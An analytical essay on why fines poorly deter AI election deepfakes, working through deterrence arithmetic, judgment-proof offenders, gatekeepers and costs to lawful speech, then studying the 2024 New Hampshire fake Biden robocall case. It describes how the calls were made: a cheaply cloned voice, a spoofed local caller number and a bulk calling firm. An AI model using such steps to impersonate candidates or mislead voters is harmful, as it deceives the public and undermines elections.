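# Deterring AI misuse that pays off before the law can act

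## How penalties deter, and what changes when the benefit comes first

Deterrence means discouraging people from doing something by threatening a penalty. Fines, prison terms and civil damages all work this way, at least in part. They come after the act, but they discourage it because people expect them. Economists have studied deterrence formally since the 1960s, and their basic result is that a threat works when the penalty a person expects for breaking a rule is at least as large as the gain. Some misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to deter this way because the wrongdoer collects the gain within hours or days, nobody can undo it afterwards, and the legal penalty follows months or years later, if at all.

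In an invented example, two candidates for governor are level in the polls. On the Sunday night before a Tuesday vote, a consultant for one of them uses a voice-cloning program to make and post an audio clip in which the other candidate seems to admit taking money from a building contractor. The opponent denies it on Monday and some newspapers report the denial, but many voters hear only the clip. On Tuesday the consultant's candidate wins narrowly. Two years later, with half of the governor's term still to serve, a court fines the consultant $10,000.

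The clip is a deepfake, meaning audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. It is a late-campaign deepfake because it shows a candidate or official and comes out so close to the vote that there is little time to answer it. The $10,000 is a fixed fine if the law sets its amount or ceiling without regard to what the wrongdoer gained. The expected penalty is the size of a penalty multiplied by the probability that the wrongdoer bears it. If three in ten such consultants pay the $10,000, the expected penalty is $3,000.

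### The deterrence condition

The standard formal account is that of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, assumed that people weigh a crime as they weigh any other choice. They commit an offence if the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. Offenders need no unusual motives on this view, only different benefits and costs. The expected utility of an offence is

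EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence (with any satisfaction it brings put into money terms), f is the punishment, also in money terms, and p is the probability of conviction. U is the utility a person gets from a given sum. With probability p the offender ends up with the income less the punishment, and otherwise with the whole income.

For someone who is neutral about risk, and so cares only about the average outcome, the expression comes down to Y − p·f. Write B for the benefit and F for the fine, and suppose that staying within the law is worth zero. The threat then deters the act when

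p·F ≥ B

In Becker's model, the offender keeps the income Y whether or not he is convicted. This overstates the gain from theft when the court returns the money to its owner. With full repayment on conviction, the condition for deterrence becomes p·(F + B) ≥ B, and the necessary fine falls by exactly B. The original condition fits the hypothetical election, because fining the consultant leaves the governor in office.

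The condition also suggests a cheap way to enforce the law. Catching people costs money, while a fine uses few resources because it only transfers money from the offender to everyone else. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state can cut the probability of conviction, raise the fine by the same percentage, and save on policing without losing deterrence. At the limit, fines would be very rare and very large. One obstacle, which Becker mentioned, is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. Another is that the state must be able to raise the fine, and for late-campaign deepfakes it often cannot.

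There are no dates in p·F ≥ B. To bring them in, let T be the number of years between the benefit and the payment, and let r be the rate at which the wrongdoer discounts the future. A fine of F that falls due in T years then weighs only F/(1+r)^T at the moment of decision, and the condition is

p·F/(1+r)^T ≥ B

For an election, B is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the office. That value goes well beyond salary and includes power over policy, jobs for allies, and anything else that makes the office worth winning to the candidate and the people around them.

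Suppose the office is worth $10 million to the candidate's side in the invented campaign, and the fake raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, so B is $200,000. The fine is $10,000, the chance of paying it is 0.3, the delay is two years and the discount rate is 5%. The expected penalty of $3,000 is worth about $2,720 on the night of the offence. To deter the act, the fine would have to be $735,000. Even with no delay, it would have to be about $667,000.

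So the penalty is too small by a factor of about 73.5. The benefit is 20 times the fine, the 70% chance of never paying multiplies that by 3.3, and the two-year wait multiplies it by another 1.1. Even if every such consultant paid the $10,000 on the day of the offence, the fine would fall $190,000 short of the benefit.

The size of the benefit is the least certain of these inputs, because nobody can measure in advance how far one clip will move a vote. But even if the fake raised the chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, deterring it would take a fine of $73,500, more than seven times the actual $10,000. The $10,000 fine deters only when the expected increase is below about 0.03 points.

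### How much does delay matter?

A company might use a discount rate of around 5% for an investment. A campaign in its last week may discount the future far more steeply, and a candidate who expects to leave politics after a defeat may hardly care about a fine two years away. The table shows the fine needed for longer delays and higher discount rates in the same invented case, where B is $200,000 and p is 0.3.

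| Delay before payment | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $667,000 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| 1 year | $700,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 years | $735,000 | $960,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 5 years | $851,000 | $1,659,000 | $5,063,000 |

Delay can matter a lot, but only when the wait is long and the offender is extremely impatient. At a discount rate of 50% a year, a dollar due in twelve months is worth 67 cents today. Even at that rate, a two-year delay raises the necessary fine by less than a fall in p from 0.3 to 0.1 would.

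Delay also lowers p. Over two years, witnesses forget, accounts and logs disappear, and a wrongdoer can move money or leave the country. The calculation should include these effects in p rather than in the discount rate.

Research on real punishment has tried to separate the effect of swiftness from those of certainty and severity. In *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats into a Model of General Deterrence*, Nagin and Pogarsky (2001) surveyed 252 college students about drunk driving, varying the likelihood, severity and delay of punishment. Students said they were less willing to drive drunk when punishment was more likely or more severe, but delay made no detectable difference. Certainty had a much more robust effect than severity, and severity mattered less to students who were more focused on the present. Stated intentions about an imagined evening are weak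 evidence of how people behave, but the design isolates the effect of delay, which field studies can rarely do.

The best-known field evidence for swift punishment comes from Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE. Judges warned probationers that every violation would bring a short jail stay almost at once. Probationers took random drug tests, and police arrested those who failed a test or missed an appointment, usually jailing them for a few days. Under ordinary probation, officers had often let many violations pass before asking a court for a long prison term. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, reported a randomised trial with 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, against 47% of the comparison group. Drug tests were positive 13% of the time against 46%,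 and courts revoked the probation of 7% against 15%.

A larger trial did not reproduce the main result. Lattimore, MacKenzie, Zajac and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to a HOPE-style programme or to probation as usual. The programme did not significantly reduce arrests overall, though one site had fewer drug arrests. The researchers rated implementation as good at all four sites, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the result.

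HOPE made punishment both more certain and faster, so even its success in Hawaii cannot show how much speed contributed. Its setting also differs greatly from an election. A probationer is known to the court, gives samples on demand and can learn from a first night in jail that the threat is real. The maker of a late-campaign deepfake may be unknown and may need to break the rule only once. Neither trial tested people who plan a single act for a large political or financial gain, so the case that a faster fine would deter them rests on the arithmetic above. By that arithmetic, speed matters little as long as the fine stays small. It matters much more if it allows someone to intervene before the vote and reduce the benefit itself.

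### What does break deterrence

The cap on the fine is the largest single factor in the invented case. Another problem with a fixed fine is that the benefit varies enormously from one contest to another. Suppose a seat on a school board is worth $20,000 to a candidate. A fake that raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points is worth $400, and the same $10,000 fine, at the same odds and with the same delay, easily deters it. A statutory amount that is ample for small races will be trivial for large ones, where a fake does the most damage.

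The probability of paying, p, is the product of several probabilities. Someone has to identify the author, a court or agency has to find against them, and the state has to collect. If the chances of these are 80%, 75% and 50%, p is 0.3, as in the example. If the chance of identifying the author is only 8%, which may still be too high for an anonymous upload through a foreign server, p falls to 0.03 and the fine needed to deter rises to $7.35 million.

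In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed distinguishing wrongdoers who are never caught from those who cannot pay, because earlier writers had used the terms for them interchangeably. The distinction matters because a larger fine can, in theory, make up for a low chance of being caught, but not for an inability to pay.

A person is judgment-proof when they have too few assets, or are too far out of reach, for anyone to collect a fine or damages from them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), the classic analysis, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can lose no more than they have. F in the deterrence condition therefore becomes the smaller of the fine and the wrongdoer's assets. If the consultant in the example has $50,000, that is the most they can lose to any fine.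 With a 30% chance of having to pay it in two years, their expected loss is about $13,600 in today's money, against a benefit of $200,000. Raising the fine above $50,000 would not deter them any further. The same limit applies to the $6 million fine that an American regulator imposed over a fake call in New Hampshire in 2024.

Shavell's model concerns accidents, where a careless party risks doing harm without wanting to, so not all of it applies to deliberate deception. One finding that does apply is that people deciding whether to take up a dangerous activity compare their benefit with what they could lose, when they should compare it with the harm they could cause. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Shavell also finds that people with modest assets take more care under a negligence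 rule, where proper care frees them from liability completely, than under strict liability, where care only makes liability less likely. A clear way to comply therefore has some deterrent value of its own, though probably not for someone whose whole purpose is to deceive.

Compulsory insurance, one of the remedies Shavell considered, does little here. An insurer can charge a careless driver more, but contracts that cover deliberate wrongdoing are often void, and someone secretly making a fake would not apply for a policy. Prison is more promising because, as Shavell noted, it may deter people whose assets are too small for a fine to matter. To include a prison term in the condition, Becker converts it to its money equivalent, which includes lost earnings and the value a person puts on freedom. If the consultant would pay $1 million to avoid a sentence, a 30% chance of serving it in two years'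 time is equivalent to losing about $272,000 today, which is enough to deter the crime. But prison burdens society as well as the prisoner, and it is a threat only to people the police can identify and reach.

It can also matter who pays the penalty. In the example, the consultant pays the fine and the candidate gets the office. If both had ample money, this might not matter much, since a consultant facing a large expected penalty would demand a fee to match and the candidate would bear the cost. Pommey (2026) uses the name "Equivalence Theorem" for the idea that the division of penalties is irrelevant, and shows that it fails when the people involved are judgment-proof. In some cases the regulator should then impose the whole penalty on the principal, the party who hired the other. For example, a consultant with only $5,000 to lose and a 30% chance of losing it will ask for about $1,500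 to cover the risk, which is far less than the $200,000 the benefit is worth to the campaign.

Holding the candidate responsible closes this gap but may create other problems. Shavell's condition for extending liability to another party is that the party has assets at stake and can control the wrongdoer. A candidate can control a hired consultant but not a stranger who supports the campaign. If the candidate were also responsible for what strangers did, an opponent could post a fake to get the candidate punished.

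Winning may also lower the chance of punishment, so the people who gain most from the fake may be the least likely to be punished. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, studied bribes to officials who then fail to report violations. Such bribes weaken deterrence because they cost less than the sanction. Raising the sanction may not restore deterrence, and the state may do better to spend money on detecting and punishing the corruption. A new governor may not need to bribe anyone, since the office can bring influence over appointments, budgets and prosecutors' priorities. If victory cuts the chance of punishment from 0.3 to 0.1, the fine needed to deter the fake rises from $735,000 to about $2.2 million.

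Last, the gain may be impossible to return. A court can order a fraudster to return money that is still in an account, but a candidate cannot give back votes won with a deceptive clip. Once the winner has signed laws and filled posts, there is no simple way to restore the situation before the vote. Voiding an election, which means cancelling its result because of how it was obtained, takes away the office and so changes the calculation far more than a fine does, but it seriously harms people who voted honestly by cancelling their votes too.

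### When prevention does better than punishment

Economists have asked for decades when the law should wait for harm and when it should act in advance. Wittman (1977), in *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability*, treated this largely as a question of whether it is cheaper to monitor what people do or what results. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four deciding factors: differences in knowledge between the authorities and private parties, the possibility that the wrongdoer cannot pay in full, the chance that the wrongdoer is not sued, and administrative costs. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorted enforcement methods by the type of sanction, when it applies, and who brings the action.

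*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives a fuller version of that scheme. The law can intervene before an act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, or only after harm occurs. The example of prevention is a fence around a reservoir, which is better than a fine if polluters are hard to catch and the fence is cheap. By contrast, putting a police officer in every car would prevent a great deal of bad driving but cost far too much, so society punishes bad driving afterwards.

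Late-campaign deepfakes fit neither example well. Whoever makes one may be unable to pay and may never face a case, and both facts favour prevention. But before a clip spreads, an official often cannot tell whether it is real, or whether a fake is a lie or an obvious joke. Shavell's general rule is that the less the state knows about an act compared with the people doing it, the later it should step in. The administrative cost of prevention depends on whether something like a fence exists, and checking every political clip in the week before a vote would be closer to the officer in the passenger seat.

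Before trial, a court can issue a preliminary injunction, an order to do or stop something, to prevent harm that a later judgment could not repair. Shavell regards injunctions as useful against firms that could do great harm but own too little for fines to deter them. But he observes that courts mostly use them against continuing nuisances such as noise or foul smells, where past behaviour gives the judge good evidence. A judge would have much less evidence about a fake that appears two days before a vote. An injunction against speech may also be a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow prior restraints.

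Act-based sanctions fall between preventing an act and waiting for it to cause harm. They penalize a forbidden act whether or not harm follows, while harm-based sanctions apply only after harm has occurred. In Shavell's numerical example, an act brings the person who commits it a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only after harm deters only people who own at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A penalty of 100 imposed every time someone commits the act deters anyone who owns at least 50. Act-based sanctions can therefore deter people who own too little for a harm-based sanction to deter them.

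The difference is very large for elections. In the invented campaign, the fake raises the chance of winning by 2 points, so it changes the result in about 2 elections out of 100. A penalty due only when the fake decided the outcome would have to be $10 million, even if the court identified every author and collected immediately. An act-based fine on the same terms would have to be $200,000. A harm-based rule would also require proof that the clip changed the outcome, which is seldom possible with a secret ballot.

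An act-based rule requires lawmakers to say in advance which acts are bad enough to punish. According to Shavell, safety regulation tends to cover things a regulator can judge with some confidence and check easily, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and to leave out details such as how much wood is in the basement. Checking whether someone released an unlabelled AI imitation of a candidate's voice is fairly similar to checking for sprinklers, but judging whether a clip gives a misleading impression is much harder.

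Military strategists draw a related distinction between deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, and deterrence by denial, which makes the act harder to carry out or less likely to succeed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI misuse. One of its examples is election manipulation with synthetic media. To discourage attempts, the paper lists criminal penalties and checks that social media accounts belong to real people. To stop fakes from misleading voters, it lists public awareness campaigns, records of where a piece of media came from, and detection tools. For the aftermath, it lists investigations and, in extreme cases, a fresh election. The paper offers these measures as illustrations and makes no claim about how well they work.

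Denial enters the deterrence condition on the side of the benefit. Let q be the share of the benefit that blocking, removal or a prompt and credible correction takes away, and let c be what the attempt costs in money and effort. The act no longer pays when

c + p·F/(1+r)^T ≥ (1 − q)·B

With the $10,000 fine and a negligible cost of production, q would have to reach 98.6% to deter the invented campaign. With a $100,000 fine, it would have to reach about 86%. A higher fine lowers the q required, and vice versa, provided that the penalty applies to the attempt. Under a harm-based rule, someone whose fake is blocked faces no penalty and can try again from another account. AI makes this worse by keeping c low, so another attempt takes little more than the time to upload it.

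*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) reaches a similar conclusion about accidents with a different argument. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator does not know enough about the risks, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Either can be better than the other, and using both is generally better than relying on one.

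### Gatekeepers

The nearest thing to a fence around an election is a gatekeeper, a firm such as a phone carrier, platform or bank that the wrongdoer needs and that can block the act. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) sets out four conditions under which the law should make third parties of this kind responsible for stopping misconduct. The misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. The firms must lack enough reason of their own to stop it. They must be able to stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Finally, legal rules must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

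Deepfakes released before a vote easily meet the first of these conditions, but it is doubtful that they meet the one about alternatives. If one platform turns away a deepfake's creator, they can use another platform or a private messaging group, and once a clip is circulating, other people will copy it. Banks are in a stronger position against fraud because a payment usually has to pass through a bank, which can sometimes hold it.

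Gatekeepers such as large platforms and carriers are easier to deter than authors because they gain very little from any one clip. They also have known addresses and assets worth seizing, and they expect to be in business next year. Suppose a platform earns $50 from a clip and faces a $10,000 fine for leaving up an unlawful one. The fine is too small to deter an author who stands to gain $200,000, but it is 200 times what the platform earns from the clip.

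That imbalance also gives the platform a reason to remove genuine clips. On these invented figures, it does best to remove any clip that it thinks has more than a 0.5% chance of being unlawful. It would remove a clip that was 99% certain to be genuine, because doing so costs it only $50 and it does not bear the loss to the speaker and to voters. A smaller fine, or a duty that begins only after a court or regulator has identified the clip, would reduce the problem, but waiting for official notice uses up hours that matter in the last days of a campaign.

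### The cost to lawful conduct

Courts, regulators and platforms all make mistakes, and people who have done nothing wrong take that risk into account. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make litigation unpredictable, which discourages firms from useful as well as harmful activity. This matters most when the activity is worth more to society than to the firm.

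Political speech is probably like this. A satirist might earn a few hundred dollars from an AI parody of a governor, while everyone benefits from being able to mock people in power openly. Suppose the law adopts the $735,000 fine that would deter the hypothetical campaign, and a lawful parodist has a 1% chance of having to pay it by mistake. After the same two-year delay, the parodist's expected cost is about $6,700, and most would give up. With the $10,000 fine, the expected cost is about $91, which many would accept. Unless errors are very rare, a fine large enough to stop a determined cheat would therefore also silence honest people who have much less to gain.

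Prevention is also difficult, because it must sort a small number of unlawful clips from a much larger number of lawful ones. If 10,000 political clips appear in the last week of a campaign and 100 are unlawful deepfakes, a review system that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly removes 2% of the lawful clips will take down 95 fakes and 198 lawful clips. About two in three removals would be mistakes, made in the week when an appeal is least likely to succeed in time. An official who orders removals may also belong to the party that benefits from them, a danger with no close parallel in hotel fire safety.

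Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose setting standards in advance, based on what the authorities can learn about the risks, and letting compliance reduce the penalty or rule out liability. A similar rule for political media would protect the maker of a parody who gives it a plain and lasting label. This would help honest speakers, who would know before publishing whether they were protected. By itself, it would do little to stop the consultant in the example, whose clip is worth $200,000 only as long as nobody labels it.

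## New Hampshire, 2024: a $6 million fine for a fake Biden call

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state answered calls from what sounded like President Joe Biden. The voice asked them to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had written the script and paid for an AI imitation of Biden's voice.

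The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million. That is 600 times the fine in the hypothetical campaign for governor. Investigators identified Kramer within weeks, and he admitted what he had done. Conditions for imposing a fine are rarely this good, yet Kramer has refused to pay.

### A $150 voice and an hour of calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the most detailed account ("forfeiture" is the agency's word for a fine). On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that delivers recorded messages by phone, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The script included the word "malarkey", which Kramer considered Biden's catchphrase. The magician used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software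 and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on Kramer's behalf.

Kramer also spoofed the caller number, meaning that the calls displayed a false one. He wanted a number that people would answer, and he told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to pick up when the call comes from their own state. He looked through campaign finance filings and chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a group that asked voters to write Biden's name on the ballot.

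He had told Voice Broadcasting to begin at 6:15 p.m. At 6:17 the former chair heard from a man who had just received a political call from that number, and by about 8 p.m. ten more calls had come in from unfamiliar numbers. Voice Broadcasting had already placed the last of 9,581 calls at 7:12 p.m., about an hour after the first.

No court or regulator could have stepped in during that hour, but the denials came quickly. The former chair spent the rest of the evening and all of Monday correcting the message, and reported it to the state attorney general on Monday morning. The White House told reporters that day that the recording was fake. The attorney general's office announced an investigation on Monday, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). Voters had most of a day to hear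 that the call was false before the polls opened.

### How the FCC arrived at $6 million

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, a law about caller ID rather than elections or AI. It forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC had to show what Kramer intended, but not that the calls had fooled anyone or kept anyone at home. The fine is therefore an act-based sanction, and the agency never had to estimate how many votes Biden lost because of the calls.

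FCC staff checked a sample of 3,000 calls and confirmed that each used the spoofed number. The commissioners started from $1,000 a call, their usual figure for mass spoofing, and doubled it because they found the conduct intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. The fine for the 3,000 calls was therefore $6 million.

The legal maximum was $14,067 a call, which would have allowed a fine of about $42.2 million for the sample or about $134.8 million for all 9,581 calls. The FCC said it chose a much smaller fine because checking every call can take a long time and because it had concluded in earlier cases that larger fines were unlikely to achieve more.

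That is probably right for an individual offender, because few political consultants have even $6 million. The law requires the FCC to consider ability to pay, among other factors. But Kramer never gave a substantive reply to the proposed fine, though he confirmed by email that he had received it, and the final order does not estimate his assets.

Unlike the flat $10,000 fine in the invented campaign, a fine of up to $14,067 per call can add up to a larger total when a fake is sent to more phones. That works only if reaching more people requires more acts by the offender. Someone who posts a clip online once and leaves strangers to copy it has committed one act, however many people see it.

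### Twenty-two months of proceedings

| Event | Date | Days after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 23 January 2024 | 2 |
| Kramer publicly admits responsibility | 26 February 2024 | 36 |
| FCC proposes the fine; state charges announced | 23 May 2024 | 123 |
| FCC releases its final order | 30 September 2024 | 253 |
| Jury acquits Kramer of all state charges | 13 June 2025 | 509 |
| Federal judge approves civil damages of $22,500 | 20 November 2025 | 669 |
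| Supreme Court rules on FCC fines | 4 June 2026 | 865 |
| Last chance to sue for the $6 million | Late September 2029 | About 2,080 |

The FCC moved fast by the standards of American litigation, proposing the fine in four months and finalizing the amount in a little over eight. But the calls were meant to affect a vote two days away, and the FCC didn't propose the fine until 121 days after that vote.

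The criminal case carried the heaviest potential penalties. Prosecutors in several counties brought charges that were tried together, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each with a maximum of one year. The jury acquitted him of all 22 counts.

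Kramer argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll rather than a real election. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar, and the state had voted early anyway. On the impersonation charges, according to CBS News, the defence said that the recording never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. Biden had not put his name on the ballot or campaigned in the state.

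CBS News inferred from the verdict that jurors "apparently agreed". The argument about impersonation fits the wording of the charge fairly well, even though Biden won the primary through write-in votes. The straw-poll argument looks weaker, because the party seated the state's delegates at its national convention. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and called the stunt "my one good deed this year". The jury may simply have believed him.

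Kramer did lose the civil case, mainly because he did not respond to it, so the court treated the factual claims in the complaint as true. The League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, and three voters who had received the call had sued him in March 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found that each voter was due $500 under a federal law on automated calls and $2,000 under two state election laws. The judge recommended tripling that $2,500 to $7,500 a person because Kramer had acted knowingly.

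All three voters had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all had voted. They still won money because these laws, like the one behind the FCC fine, are act-based. Kramer's acquittal did not protect him from the civil claims, which rested on different laws and needed only proof that they were more likely true than not. He filed no objection, and a district judge approved the award in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025).

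Only three voters sued Kramer, though statutory damages of $7,500 for each of the 9,581 calls would have totaled about $71.9 million. Suing a man in another state for $7,500 is not worth most people's time.

The judgment also permanently bans Kramer from specific acts nationwide, including making automated election calls that use a manipulated recording of someone without that person's consent. The plaintiffs had wanted an order telling him to obey the relevant laws in general, but the magistrate judge rejected this as too vague to enforce. Earlier in the case, the court denied the League of Women Voters' request for a preliminary injunction, partly because it saw no danger of irreparable harm in the meantime.

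Within days of the judgment, Kramer said he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email, AP reported in *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. He called the lawsuit a publicity stunt. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would explore further action if he did not pay.

### An order that nobody has to pay

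When the FCC fined Kramer, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned anyone thinking of making such calls that "we will find you and you will pay". But in June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) that an FCC fine of this kind does not by itself oblige anyone to pay.

The case arose from FCC fines of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then challenged the fines in court. They argued that punishing them without a jury violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. The Court ruled against them 8–1 because, on the majority's reading of the law, the FCC's orders do not settle what anyone owes.

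As Chief Justice John Roberts described the procedure, the FCC sends a notice of what it thinks someone did wrong, considers any reply, and issues an order naming a sum. The recipient can pay and ask an appeals court to review the order. If the recipient does nothing, the FCC can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can choose to sue within five years of the order. Any lawsuit starts from scratch, with a jury if the defendant insists on one, and the FCC's findings carry no weight.

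Until the government wins that lawsuit, the FCC cannot seize the recipient's assets or place a claim on their property. The unpaid fine carries no interest or late penalty. The FCC may not hold the unpaid order against the recipient in other proceedings, although it can reexamine the underlying facts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, used to have stronger powers to collect the fines it imposed in-house, such as taking money from wages. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the agency could not impose those fines without a jury.

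The FCC fined Kramer under the same procedure, so he has broken no legal duty by not paying the $6 million. He does have to pay the $22,500, with interest until he does, because it comes from a court judgment.

The ruling may encourage others to refuse to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now wait to see whether the government sues, but adds that lawsuits are expensive and that refusing could harm a company's reputation. Firms that depend on the FCC for licences and approvals often settle to protect that relationship. A political consultant who needs nothing from the agency has no such reason to settle, so the fine is least likely to deter outsiders who might make one fake call and disappear.

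No news of a suit to collect Kramer's fine had appeared by early December 2026, though a quiet filing could have gone unnoticed. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) concludes that a fine is "effectively unenforceable" if the Justice Department declines to sue. One of the three lawyers who wrote it, Loyaan Egal, led the FCC's enforcement bureau when it pursued Kramer. The lawyers expect the department to weigh its staff and priorities, the strength of the evidence and even unrelated policy concerns. According to notes for The High Court Report, a legal podcast, the phone companies claimed that no carrier had received a jury trial under this system in 47 years. That figure comes from one side of the dispute, and carriers that pay or settle never need a trial.

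Five years is also long enough for politics to change. In 2024 the Justice Department helped with the investigation and filed a statement supporting the League's right to sue. Trump then won the presidency, and by late 2025 AP saw signs that the FCC was moving towards looser regulation. None of this means that the department has decided to let Kramer off. But the deadline also falls after the 2028 election, and any change of administration could reduce support for collecting an old fine.

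### What the $6 million was worth as a threat

For Kramer to pay the fine, the Justice Department has to sue, a jury has to find against him, and the government has to collect. If the chances of these are 25%, 80% and 50%, the chance that he pays is 10%, and the expected penalty is $600,000. These figures are guesses, so the table includes a higher and a lower value. It also shows what the expected penalty is worth at the time of the call if payment comes five years later and the offender discounts the future at 5% a year. It does so first for someone who could pay in full, then for someone who owns only $200,000.

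| Chance of paying | Expected penalty | After five years' delay | After delay, with $200,000 in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,000,000 | $2,351,000 | $78,000 |
| 10% | $600,000 | $470,000 | $16,000 |
| 1% | $60,000 | $47,000 | $1,600 |

In the invented campaign for governor, the fake was worth $200,000. A $6 million fine would deter a consultant who had $6 million to lose, as long as the chance of paying it was above about 4.3%. A consultant with only $200,000 in assets would still gain from making the fake, even if certain to lose all of it in five years, because that loss would be equivalent to losing about $157,000 today.

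These percentages assume that investigators have already found the caller. Someone deciding whether to make the call would also consider the chance of being found, and might badly misjudge it. The magician said in a court statement cited by the FCC that Kramer had said nobody could trace the call because the number was spoofed. If a caller puts the chance of being found at 5%, the 10% falls to 0.5% and the expected penalty to $30,000, before accounting for delay.

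Kramer was wrong about tracing. An industry group that traces suspicious calls led investigators to Lingo Telecom, which had put many of the calls onto the phone network. Lingo named Life Corporation, whose equipment had made the calls, and Life Corporation named its sister company Voice Broadcasting and the client, Kramer. Life Corporation's reply to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls and more than two weeks before the magician told the story to NBC News. Finding the author of a late-campaign deepfake is probably harder than this case suggests, because a phone call leaves billing records with every company that handles it, while a video uploaded through a foreign server may leave no similar records.

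Besides being fined, Kramer spent more than a year facing charges that could have brought decades in prison, and he presumably had to pay for a defence, even though he won the case. The state election laws and the FCC's power to fine spoofers already existed in January 2024, but they did not stop him. This is weak evidence that such laws fail in general, because nobody can count the consultants who considered a similar call and decided against it.

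### What did Kramer stand to gain?

In the invented campaign, the benefit was a better chance of winning an office. Kramer says he was not seeking that. He told jurors that people kept calling him about using AI in campaigns, that the lack of rules worried him, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it.

Some evidence supports his account. He told investigators that he picked the former party chair partly for their media contacts, which makes sense if he wanted press coverage. He also got the result he says he wanted when the FCC confirmed on 8 February 2024, 18 days after the call, that existing federal limits on artificial voices in automated calls apply to AI-cloned voices.

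Other evidence suggests that Kramer hoped to stay hidden. On the Monday morning he sent the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh". The magician later reported also being asked to delete their emails. Kramer did not publicly admit his role until three days after the magician exposed him. He had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, although both Kramer and the Phillips campaign say the campaign knew nothing about the calls. His silence is not conclusive, because a stunt of this kind works only while people think the call might be genuine.

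If Kramer's account is true, punishment may even have helped him, because each charge, fine and court hearing drew more attention to the danger he said he was warning about. A penalty meant to deter people who want votes can therefore backfire when the offender wants publicity. For the same reason, the case cannot show whether a prompt and certain $6 million fine would deter a consultant who was trying to win. It is much better evidence of how long a penalty takes and how many ways it can fail.

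### The phone companies settled sooner

The calls led to quicker results against the companies that carried them. On 6 February 2024, 16 days after the calls, the FCC told Lingo to stop putting illegal robocalls onto the network. It also announced that other phone companies could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it did not act effectively within 48 hours. That would have threatened Lingo's whole business, and carrying fewer than 10,000 short calls cannot have earned it enough to justify the risk.

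In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for breaking its rules on verifying caller numbers. Lingo strongly disagreed and accused the agency of applying new rules retroactively. But in August, 213 days after the calls, it agreed to pay $1 million, as WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* reports. It also agreed to check more carefully who its customers were and follow strict rules for authenticating caller numbers. The government got its money from Lingo, although Kramer had faced a fine three times as large as the one first proposed for the company.

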